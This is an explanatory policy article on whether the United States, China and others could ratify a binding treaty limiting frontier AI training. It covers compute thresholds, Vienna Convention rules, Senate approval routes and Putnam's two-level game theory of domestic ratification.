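# Can states ratify a binding international agreement on frontier AI?

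## What makes an international AI agreement binding?

An international agreement on frontier AI is a set of promises between governments about the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few firms build at very high cost. It could limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model, or specify what a government must tell its rivals about the models on its territory. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2023, but as of December 2026 no treaty limits how firms train these models.

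Rival governments would first have to agree on terms, then get those terms accepted at home. The president or minister who signs a text usually cannot commit the country alone, because a legislature or a ruling party has to approve it. The people whose conduct has to change work for companies, which do not sign the agreement. A government can therefore sign an AI agreement in good faith and still be unable to carry it out.

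### Frontier models and the firms that train them

Most proposals identify frontier models by a training compute threshold, a limit or trigger based on the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the threshold as a first filter. Capabilities tend to rise with training compute, and inspectors can count the chips that supply it because they come from a concentrated supply chain. The treaty proposals reviewed in the paper set the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) reports that the EU presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though the developer may rebut this, while California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26. California and New York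 also count the compute used for later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 400,000 times the lowest threshold in the treaty proposals.

Training-compute thresholds become outdated quickly. The Biden administration chose 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model had reached it, and Maldonado cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, such as by deriving a small model from a large one. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. An outdated threshold is harder to fix in a treaty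 than in a national statute, because changing it requires the consent of other states.

The duties would fall mostly on companies in two countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Most of the largest models also come from these two countries. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified by about mid-2025 as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, 26 came from American firms, four from Chinese firms, two from Mistral in France and one from Saudi Aramco.

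The number of ratifying states is a poor measure of an agreement's success. Most governments could accept a limit on frontier training and give up almost nothing, because nobody on their territory trains at that scale. But the United States and China would be promising to restrain some of their most valuable companies.

### Treaties and political commitments

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making and leaving treaties. Under Article 2, a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs. An agreement's title makes no difference, so a "protocol" or an "accord" can be a treaty. In *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, Kirgis (1997) writes that the test is whether the parties intend the agreement to have legal effect.

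American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do, for an agreement the president makes under Article II of the US Constitution with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents have long made most international commitments by other means. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that "executive agreements" bind the country under international law without the two-thirds vote. Some rest on ordinary legislation and others on the president's own powers. Other governments would regard all of these as treaties. An AI agreement that could not win a two-thirds vote in the Senate might therefore still become binding, if the law allowed another route. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but its courts and executive branch generally treat it as a statement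 of customary law.

A political commitment, by contrast, creates no legal duty. It can still matter: Mulligan cites the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 countries made non-binding promises on borders and human rights. Drafters who want a non-binding arrangement have to say so clearly, since the US State Department presumes that an arrangement is legally binding if the text doesn't specify the governing law. In AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) binds the states that ratify it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI firms made at a summit in Seoul the same year, are not legally binding, so a firm that drops one may face criticism but does not break the law by doing so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these commitments with several laws on frontier AI and notes that they lack the whistleblower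 protections found in most of the others.

### One agreement from negotiation to withdrawal

Suppose the United States, China and a few other states want to agree that nobody on their territory may train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP until inspectors have approved the developer's safety measures.

Negotiators can fail to agree on a numerical limit or on who the inspectors are. They can also agree on a text without anyone having checked whether it has support at home. In the United States, the president alone conducts treaty negotiations and, as Mulligan notes, generally does not consult the Senate during them. Senators may therefore first weigh in after the other side has accepted the wording.

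The next step is signature, which under the Vienna Convention binds a state only if the parties have agreed that it should. For a matter this large, they would almost certainly require ratification as well. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, however, Article 18 obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Letting a firm start a 10^28 FLOP run the week after signing would probably breach that duty. This is uncertain because, as Gragl and Fitzmaurice's *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* points out, the article does not specify when a state is in breach, and the consequences are just as unclear. Firms that expect a limit would have a strong incentive to train as much as they can before the treaty takes effect.

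Each state then needs domestic approval. The vote may fail, or party leaders may never hold it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the incoming Senate as 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, so if every senator voted, an Article II treaty would need at least 11 Republicans even with all the Democrats in favour. The Senate also often attaches conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them. Some are reservations, which change what the treaty requires of the United States. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation to a treaty among a few states that all depend on each other's full compliance needs every party's acceptance. A reservation added to win over the last few senators could therefore reopen negotiations with China.

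In law, a state ratifies a treaty by its own act towards the other parties, usually by exchanging or depositing a formal document. The US Senate consents to ratification but does not carry it out, and a president who has that consent can still withhold the document. If a leader ratifies without the approval that domestic law requires, Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the state invalidate its consent only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

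The agreement enters into force on the terms set in its text. If the text sets none, every negotiating state has to consent first, so any one of them can delay or block it. States can apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, but a state can normally stop doing so by giving notice that it will not join. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

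The agreement binds states, while firms still answer to domestic law. Some treaty provisions take effect directly in American courts. Others, called non-self-executing, bind the United States internationally, but its courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. A training limit would probably be non-self-executing, since it needs inspectors, penalties and a budget. If Congress failed to act, a firm could lawfully train a model that put the United States in breach, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the government could not use its own law as an excuse. Congress has been slow to act on a much milder measure, the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still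 waiting for a committee hearing in September and that its sponsor hoped for one in November.

Parties to an agreement will need more than public information to verify each other's compliance. When a developer does not disclose its figures, Epoch AI has to infer training compute from a model's test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had crossed the 10^25 threshold. Inspectors would need access to data centres, which exposes secrets. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, treats this trade-off between transparency and security as a main political hurdle for any agreement on advanced AI. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million high-end chips (counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100) into China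 by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

Most drafters would include a clause letting parties withdraw. Its notice period matters because a state could use that time to prepare a training run for the day its duties end. Without such a clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. A state could also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and it would be hard to argue that rapid AI progress was unforeseen in 2026.

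### Is binding form worth the trouble?

Supporters of a binding agreement argue first that it is more credible, because a leader who has fought for a vote at home has shown the other side that the promise has backing beyond one office. But making an agreement binding does not create a body that can force states to comply. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other's main remedy is that it may suspend or end its own performance. This works tolerably well against a slow violation that the other side can match, but less well if the cheater has already trained a model that gives it a lasting lead. Credibility would therefore depend on early detection at least as much as on legal form.

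The argument from duration is stronger. A new government can drop its predecessor's political commitment on its first day in office, whereas leaving a treaty normally involves giving notice, and the state stays bound until the notice period ends.

A binding agreement can also change domestic law. Mulligan explains that in the United States, a self-executing treaty ranks equally with federal statutes and above state laws. This matters because California, New York and Illinois already have their own frontier AI laws. A non-binding instrument leaves existing legal powers unchanged, so a president who promised China a limit on AI training in a joint statement would gain no new authority over any company.

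However, treaties are slow compared with AI development. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace held and approval took two years, the computing power sold each quarter would be about six times as large when the treaty took effect as when it was signed.

Treaties are also hard to amend. The parties must reach a new agreement, and any party that does not accept it stays under the old terms. Yet one of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed has the parties revisit the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers want revisions every couple of months. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion because it forecasts that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models. The parties could let a technical body adjust the threshold, much as the EU's AI Act lets the European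 Commission adjust its own. Legislators would then have to approve a treaty without knowing its future limits, which would probably reduce support for it.

Finally, the ratification vote may fail, leaving the government with little to show for years of talks, whereas a political commitment could have started at once. If the government then announces that it will not join, even its interim duty under Article 18 ends.

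How much these objections matter depends on what the agreement requires. A political commitment is enough for an AI incident hotline, because officials already have the authority to run one. A training limit has to bind private companies, and unless an existing statute gives the government that power, it will need a new law. Much the same legislators would vote on that law as would have voted on the treaty, so choosing a non-binding agreement only postpones the vote.

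## How does approval at home limit what governments can agree abroad?

A vote at home influences negotiations long before it takes place, because negotiators avoid terms they expect their own legislature, or the other side's, to reject. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, gives the best-known account of this, describing international negotiation as a two-level game. Each national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A concession that makes sense at one table can be politically damaging at the other, and the leader must settle on a single policy that the people at both will tolerate.

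Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its gross national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift US controls on oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of this, though the oil price controls ended somewhat late. In each capital, a faction already wanted the promised policy for domestic reasons but was too weak to get it adopted. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant. Putnam argues that neither foreign pressure nor the domestic factions alone would have been enough to change policy. He concedes that this claim about what would have happened without the summit is hard to establish.

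### Win-sets and the yes-or-no vote

Putnam divides the process into two stages. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and each side then decides at home whether to accept it. He calls the second stage "ratification", but uses the word much more broadly than lawyers do, to cover any decision at home, formal or informal, that a country needs in order to endorse or carry out an agreement. If labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), ratification in this sense has failed, even if parliament voted for the programme. The country does not have to be a democracy. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

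This broad definition lets the theory cover one-party states and companies whose cooperation an AI agreement would need. It also makes the theory harder to apply. A Senate vote is scheduled and counted, but outsiders may not learn who holds an informal veto until somebody uses it.

The central concept is a state's win-set, which is all the agreements that would gain domestic approval in a yes-or-no decision. The decision is yes-or-no because all parties have to approve the same text. A legislature that amends the text has in effect rejected it, unless every other party accepts the change. Putnam acknowledges that the Senate bends this rule somewhat by attaching reservations. But legislators still mostly choose between the agreement in front of them and no agreement, even when most of them can think of a better one.

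Two governments can conclude an agreement only if their win-sets, the sets of deals each could get approved at home, overlap. Putnam gives the example of the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, in which one side or the other rejected several tentative deals for domestic reasons. He thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the initial win-sets did not overlap.

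Even where win-sets overlap, there may be no deal, because leaders have their own preferences and can refuse to submit a text for ratification. According to Putnam, perhaps 80% of the Senate and of the American public favoured ratifying the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted, but President Wilson refused them. The range of achievable agreements may therefore be much narrower than the overlap between the two win-sets.

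### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

Putnam identifies three kinds of influence on a win-set: preferences and coalitions at home, the institutions through which a country approves agreements, and the negotiators' strategies.

The preference that matters most is how much people think they would lose without an agreement. If they would lose little, they will reject most proposals, so their country's win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify, is small. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements than small trading countries and to drive harder bargains in those they make. For a limit on AI training, the expected loss depends heavily on what legislators believe. A senator who thinks an unrestrained race could end in disaster might accept quite a strict limit, while one who expects the United States to win the race safely would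 see any limit as a loss. An alarming accident could therefore enlarge the win-set and lead legislators to accept a text they would have rejected before.

Approval also depends on who takes part. When an agreement would mostly burden a few groups, those groups tend to have unusual influence over whether it is approved. Publicity often draws in people who worry less about the talks failing, and this seems to have left both sides less able to compromise in the Panama Canal talks. This is partly why diplomats like secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, touring the United States to rally support for the Versailles Treaty, but he failed to get it approved.

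Putnam gives an example in which division within a country makes it easier to negotiate with. The example has two possible agreements, A and B, and three groups of constituents.

| Share of constituents | Order of preference | Vote on A | Vote on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A, no agreement, B | Yes | No |
| 45% | B, no agreement, A | No | Yes |
| 10% | B, A, no agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 55% | 55% |

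Both agreements are in the win-set, although B would beat A in a direct vote. Now suppose 90% prefer A to no agreement, and no agreement to B, while the remaining 10% keep their earlier ranking. In this more united country, everyone would vote for A but only 10% for B, so the foreign government has to accept A or get no agreement, whereas the divided country could ratify either A or B.

However, this result depends on Putnam's assumption that a simple majority is enough. If approval required two-thirds, the divided country could accept neither agreement, because each has only 55% support, while the united country could still accept A. Division at home is therefore much less likely to help a treaty that needs 67 Senate votes than an agreement that needs 51.

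How much approval at home limits a government also depends on what people there disagree about. On many security questions, they all want the same thing, such as deeper cuts in the other side's weapons, and differ only in how much they would risk to get it. Division then makes negotiations more likely to fail. On other questions, people want different things, and a foreign government may find quiet allies in the other country, as the Americans did among German officials and trade unions in 1978. A limit on AI training probably involves both kinds of disagreement. Americans who fear China's progress would want the tightest possible limit on Chinese developers, but Americans who fear the technology itself would also welcome a limit on American developers.

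Linking issues can change the result of a domestic vote without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose most voters oppose lifting oil price controls, but some would switch in return for more jobs in export industries. If those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, an agreement with other governments can provide them, but a domestic bargain cannot. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage and considers it crucial to the Bonn deal. However, a package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad if every agency writes its own part of the national position, because each tends to hold the most extreme position on the issue it cares about most. In the Law of the Sea talks, the Defense Department did so on sea lanes and the Interior Department on seabed mining.

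Institutions also affect the size of the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. A two-thirds rule will almost certainly make it smaller than a simple majority would. Strong party discipline makes it larger, because the leader can count on more votes for a wider range of texts. Congress can also change its procedures. In the 1960s American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change. A 1974 trade law then guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on the next trade deal. It also set up committees of private firms to advise the negotiators, which forced the firms to confront the trade-offs in their demands.

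Kaarbo (2001), in *The domestic politics of international negotiations*, tested whether institutions matter by combining published case studies of two-level games with independent measures of how each state's institutions worked. Institutional differences between states affected how leaders played these games, though some of the effects contradicted conventional wisdom. The findings moderately support Putnam. Because other scholars had already chosen to study these cases as two-level games, the cases may not be typical of negotiations in general.

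Finally, negotiators can try to enlarge a win-set. The Carter administration offered wavering senators public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam advises judging a concession by how much it raises the chance of approval, not by its total value to the country that receives it. A modest benefit for an undecided legislator helps more than a large one for a legislator who already planned to vote yes. Foreign pressure can also change minds, but Putnam expects it to provoke a backlash more often when it comes from an adversary than from an ally. Chinese statements in favour of a treaty may therefore win few votes in the Senate and could lose some.

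### An invented example: one limit, three voting rules

The numbers in this example are invented. The United States and China are negotiating how strictly to limit AI training, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (no frontier training). China would accept only a limit of 45 or more, because a weaker one would leave the American lead intact. American senators worry about the cost to American firms, so each has a maximum they would accept. With senators ranked from most to least willing, the 51st would accept up to 60, the 60th up to 50 and the 67th up to 40. The House of Representatives would accept up to 60.

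Approval depends on the pivotal voter, the legislator whose vote decides whether the agreement gets the required majority. Who that is depends on the agreement's route through Congress.

| Majority needed in the Senate | Pivotal senator accepts up to | China accepts at least | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60 | 45 | 45 to 60 |
| 60 votes, to overcome a filibuster | 50 | 45 | 45 to 50 |
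| Two-thirds | 40 | 45 | None |

The House also has to vote when the agreement takes the form of ordinary legislation, but its maximum of 60 doesn't narrow the overlap on either of those routes. Each senator's opinion is the same in every row, so the voting rule alone turns a fairly easy negotiation into an impossible one.

The president decides to seek two-thirds anyway and offers China a side concession, such as looser export controls on some chips. In return, China lowers its minimum from 45 to 35. The concession reduces support in the Senate somewhat, and the most the 67th senator will accept falls from 40 to 37. This leaves a narrow overlap between 35 and 37, so the president could sign an agreement at 36.

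American AI companies then campaign against the treaty and persuade that senator to accept no more than 30. If none of the 33 less willing senators accepts more than 30 either, changing that one senator's mind is enough to eliminate the overlap, even though China and 66 senators would still accept 36.

Real preferences are more complicated than those in the example. Some senators would vote against not only a very strict limit but also a weak one, which they would see little point in. An agreement would also have to settle inspections and penalties. Most importantly, the example assumes that everyone knows what everyone else would accept.

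### When a government cannot deliver

In the filibuster case, suppose both governments believe the overlap runs from 45 to 50 and settle on 49. The 60th senator will accept no more than 47, so the bill fails. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, meaning that a country breaks its promise because domestic approval or implementation failed, not because its leader chose to cheat. Inspections address cheating, so they cannot prevent this kind of failure.

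The abandoned promise on the American Selling Price is Putnam's classic case of a government failing to keep a promise it made abroad. In another, the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Satō could not keep a promise he made to President Nixon in a textile dispute. Fear of such a failure can be as damaging as the failure itself. Between 1985 and 1987, German officials held back from coordinating economic policy with Washington because they doubted that President Reagan could deliver a cut in the budget deficit, however sincerely he promised one.

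If negotiators knew exactly what each legislature would accept, they would never submit a text that was bound to fail. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, confirmed this with a formal model of Putnam's theory. In the model, a signed agreement can fail at home only if the two sides have incomplete information about domestic politics. Other kinds of uncertainty about each other do not by themselves put ratification at risk.

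Asking legislators in advance what they would accept may not solve the problem, because they may not answer honestly. In a later model, *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida, 1996) found that polling constituents before the talks, or allowing a second round after a rejection, can lead them to vote strategically, which worsens the constraints on negotiators. A senator who would accept 50 has a reason to say 46 if the president will use that number in negotiations with Beijing.

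According to Putnam, a government unsure whether its partner can get a deal approved at home will demand more in return, and may exaggerate its doubts to get more. The government also cannot easily tell a real failure from a staged one, since a leader who wants to break a promise can blame the legislature. So a negotiator wants to persuade the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that anything slightly more generous to them would certainly fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany, and then described his political problems to Schmidt at length. He convinced Schmidt that lifting oil price controls immediately was impossible but that doing so by 1981 was feasible.

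Carter kept his part of the bargain by acting on oil prices, more than six months after Germany and Japan had irreversibly enacted theirs. The deal had no provisions to protect them if he reneged. Putnam infers from this that the fear of cheating is often overstated and that leaders worry more about whether their counterparts can deliver.

That inference may not hold for frontier AI. Germany risked some inflation if Carter failed to act, whereas a country that stopped a large training run while waiting for the Senate might fall behind and be unable to catch up.

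### Do tied hands bring better terms?

A difficult legislature may help a government in negotiations abroad. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who plainly cannot make a concession is in a strong position. The other side will keep pressing a president who is free to concede, but has no reason to press for a concession the Senate would reject. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. By the same logic, an entrenched dictator bargains from a weaker position than an elected leader, because a dictator's claims of trouble at home are less believable.

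Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, explain the mechanism by assuming that the parties settle near the middle of the overlap between their win-sets, the ranges of deals each could ratify at home. In the invented example, the midpoint is 52.5 under a simple majority. Under the 60-vote hurdle it falls to 47.5, a milder limit that is better for the American side. Under a two-thirds rule there is no agreement. A smaller win-set can therefore improve a country's terms, but one that is too small prevents a deal, and Schelling also warned of stalemate.

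Clark and colleagues support Schelling's claim that constraints at home can help a negotiator with the farm trade talks between the United States and the European Community from 1986 to 1993. The two had similar economic weight, yet the Europeans often did well, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to the constraints that European institutions placed on their negotiators. One negotiation is not much evidence, and a committed farm lobby might have produced the same result under other institutions. Clark and colleagues also report that formal models give different results. Milner and Rosendorff found that Schelling's claim holds only under quite limited conditions, but it holds more widely in an earlier model by Clark and Duchesne, which makes a different assumption about what each side knows.

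Later models mostly add conditions to the claim that a constraint at home helps a negotiator. In Iida's 1993 model, it may or may not improve the negotiator's terms. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models constraints on both negotiators, which is more realistic for the United States and China. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained side does better than if neither were constrained. With incomplete information, the reverse can happen, and the two sides can also delay so long that both end up worse off.

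Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that a small win-set can exclude good outcomes as well as bad ones. He also drops Putnam's assumption that legislators only compare the text with no agreement. In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and any offer they agree on goes to a ratifier, who can reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. This usually helps whichever negotiator's offers the ratifier prefers, and the effect is larger when the ratifier is more patient. On Putnam's account the ratifier should make no difference, because everyone in the model prefers any agreement to none.

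The exceptions arise when the negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. In one of Humphreys's numerical examples, adding a ratifier lowers one negotiator's payoff from 9 to 8.3 and the other's from 10 to 9.7. Governments negotiating over AI could well be impatient, since the AI systems they want to limit improve while they talk. Humphreys also assumes that no agreement is the worst outcome for everyone, which some senators would surely dispute.

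If domestic constraints are useful, leaders should sometimes create them on purpose. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, examined when a negotiator would choose to give someone else at home a veto. Negotiators would do so surprisingly often, partly because the veto conveys information that the foreign government would not otherwise believe. They would withhold it only from people whose views are too extreme. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who choose leaders based on how they expect them to bargain. In this model, a hawkish leader's supposed advantage can lead the hawk to reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse terms than a dove would.

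In practice, leaders seem to prefer looser constraints at home. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argues that executives care more about their freedom at home than about bargaining strength abroad, and use international negotiations to escape their legislatures and interest groups. Executives can do this because they control the agenda, know more than their critics, and can present parliament with a finished text to accept or reject. Moravcsik finds this pattern in four decisions in the history of the European Community, including the Treaty of Rome. War threats differ from treaties, but Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, similarly concludes that states making them prefer to keep the option of backing down.

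For an AI agreement, the two-thirds rule looks more like an obstacle than an asset. It would help American negotiators only if China believed the rule really constrained them, wanted a deal badly enough to make concessions, and could make those concessions without losing approval at home.

### Where the theory predicts and where it describes

Putnam wrote that "metaphors are not theories" and offered the two tables as a starting point for further work. The largest early follow-up was *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, with eleven case studies on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. The cases showed that the framework could make sense of very different negotiations, but they did less to test its predictions. Knopf (1993) points out in *Beyond two-level games* that Evans, in the concluding chapter, says the main findings grew out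 of the project and Putnam's article had not fully anticipated them. The researchers therefore drew these findings from the cases rather than deducing them from the theory.

One of the eleven cases, the 1980s negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over the intermediate-range nuclear missiles that threatened Europe, did not fit the theory well. The theory says that agreement should become more likely as win-sets (the range of agreements each side could get approved at home) expand, but Knopf notes that the book's chapter on these talks found that it did not. He explains this by arguing that America's European allies formed a third level, which the two-level theory left out. He adds that Putnam's framework failed to distinguish contacts between officials of different governments, between private groups in different countries, and between a government and private groups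 abroad.

Knopf argues that allied governments and European protesters pushed Washington into proposing the "zero option", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles entirely. Of the 23 American officials he interviewed for a wider project on arms control, 17 brought up these missiles or European pressure without being asked. This is good evidence that allies mattered, though officials' memories cannot show how much. Allies could also matter in AI negotiations, because some of them make chips or chipmaking equipment and would have views on any deal that restricted sales.

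Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, disputes a different part of the theory. Putnam presumes that leaders normally put their domestic position first and hesitate to alienate their usual supporters. Milne's archival research suggests that President Lyndon Johnson did neither during the Vietnam peace talks. Johnson, who had already decided not to run again, was relaxed about the prospect that Richard Nixon would defeat his own vice president, Hubert Humphrey, because he cared more about defending South Vietnam than Humphrey did. Milne concludes that the case disproves Putnam's thesis. That seems too strong, since Putnam lists a leader's own view of the national interest among the motives for negotiating, and claims only that leaders normally put their domestic position first. But the case does show that the theory explains little about a leader who is prepared to lose.

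The theory is most useful for predicting the direction of a change when other things stay the same. A higher required majority will not enlarge a win-set. If the consequences of having no agreement get worse, more legislators should be willing to accept a given text. Concessions should help ratification more when they reach undecided legislators than when they reach committed ones, and Putnam suggested checking whether governments aim their concessions and trade retaliation this way. Unlike the claim about majorities, these predictions could be wrong in a given case, so they are worth testing.

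Putnam's two-level game model is much less useful for predicting how large the overlap between the parties' win-sets is, or where in it they will settle. Putnam accepted that any testable version needs a separate theory of domestic politics to specify who has power and what they want, and he thought anything from Marxism to the study of bureaucracies could supply one. Without such a theory, the reasoning easily becomes circular, because after a treaty fails, anyone can say that it lay outside the win-set, with the failed vote as the only evidence.

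To avoid this, an analyst has to estimate the win-set before the vote, from evidence such as legislators' past votes and public commitments. Governments do this poorly. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, even though these were close allies with free newspapers and open parliaments. American and Chinese officials would have to judge each other's politics across a much wider political divide.

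## Which approval routes are open to the United States?

American presidents can make an agreement with a foreign government in four ways. The route they choose determines who has to approve the text, and therefore whose vote is pivotal.

| Route | Approval in Congress | Legal basis | What it can require of firms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Treaty Clause of the Constitution | Usually nothing until Congress passes implementing legislation | New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia |
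| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Congress's power to legislate | Anything Congress could enact as ordinary law | USMCA, the 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada |
| Sole executive agreement | None | The president's own constitutional powers | Very little, apart from settling legal claims | The 1933 settlement of claims with the Soviet Union |
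| Political commitment | None | The president's power to conduct diplomacy | Nothing by itself | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

### The treaty route and the 67th senator

For an Article II treaty, the president signs the text and sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee examines it. The committee has no deadline, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has been pending in the Senate since 1994. If the committee sends the treaty to the full Senate, senators vote on a resolution of ratification. This resolution includes any amendments to the treaty that senators have already adopted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the resolution passes, the president may ratify the treaty.

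The next table shows how many opposition votes each kind of majority would need in the Senate that meets in January 2027, if all 100 senators vote. It uses the final 56-44 result reported in KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

| Majority | Votes | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree | Democrats needed if all Republicans agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, for a treaty | 67 | 11 | 23 |
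| Three-fifths, to end debate on a bill | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Simple majority | 51 | 0 | 7 |

The number of votes a president needs from the other party depends on the president's party. Donald Trump, a Republican, is due to remain in office until January 2029, so a treaty he negotiated would need the votes of at least 23 Democrats. In the outgoing Senate, which has 53 Republicans, he would have needed 14. Each Republican who opposes the treaty adds one to these numbers.

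Because the rule counts only senators who are present, absences help a treaty's supporters. If 16 Republicans stayed away, 84 senators would remain, and the 56 Democrats would make up exactly two-thirds of them. Sixteen absences are unlikely, but a few uneasy senators could help a treaty by staying away instead of voting for it.

Presidents now seldom use Article II treaties. Between 1980 and 2000 the United States concluded 375 of them and 2,744 other binding agreements, so treaties were 12% of the total. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* counts about 20 treaties that the Senate approved during Barack Obama's presidency, while his administration concluded 524 executive agreements in its first term. These counts give a minor customs arrangement the same weight as a nuclear arms treaty, so they are a poor guide to how a president would handle an agreement as significant as a limit on AI training.

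### Ordinary legislation, the filibuster and fast track

A congressional-executive agreement requires an ordinary statute, which both houses of Congress must pass in the same form. Congress can pass it before the talks, to authorise the president to conclude an agreement within set limits, or afterwards, to approve a finished text. Democrats will control both houses from January.

A simple majority of senators can pass a bill, but The Rio Times' *Democrats Win Senate by Flipping Seven Seats* (2026) notes that most bills still need 60 votes to end debate because of the filibuster. Any 41 senators can therefore block most bills, so the 44 Republicans could do it alone. If every Democrat supported an AI agreement, it would need four Republican votes as a bill, compared with 11 as a treaty. Senators could also amend the bill and so reopen negotiations on the agreement.

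In 1974, Congress removed both problems for trade agreements by introducing a guaranteed yes-or-no vote, now called trade promotion authority, or fast track. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025), Congress first set negotiating objectives by statute. If the executive branch met the statute's requirements, no member could amend or filibuster the resulting bill, which both approved the agreement and made the necessary changes to domestic law. The United States concluded 16 free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020, and Congress approved all of them this way except the one with Jordan, which passed as a normal bill. The last fast-track statute expired in July 2021.

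No fast-track law covers AI agreements. Congress would have to pass one, and senators could filibuster it, so fast track would move the 60-vote requirement to an earlier date. This could still help, because senators would be voting on general objectives before any company knew exactly what the agreement would cost it, and the later vote would need only 51 senators. But senators who expect to dislike the final text would know that the fast-track bill was their last chance to block it with 41 votes.

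Fast-track rules also cannot fully guarantee a vote, because each house can change its own rules. In 2008, after President George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia, the House suspended the fast-track timetable for it. A Senate majority could abolish the filibuster for all legislation, as it has for nominations.

### Could Congress approve what a third of the Senate would block?

If legislation can do the same job as a treaty, the two-thirds rule seems optional. American legal scholars have argued about this since the 1940s, when supporters of the planned United Nations feared that a minority of senators would block it, as one had blocked the Treaty of Versailles. Myres McDougal and Asher Lans argued at the time that a congressional-executive agreement could replace a treaty on any subject. They relied mainly on historical practice, treating agreements that Congress had authorised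 in advance and agreements it had approved afterwards as one body of precedent.

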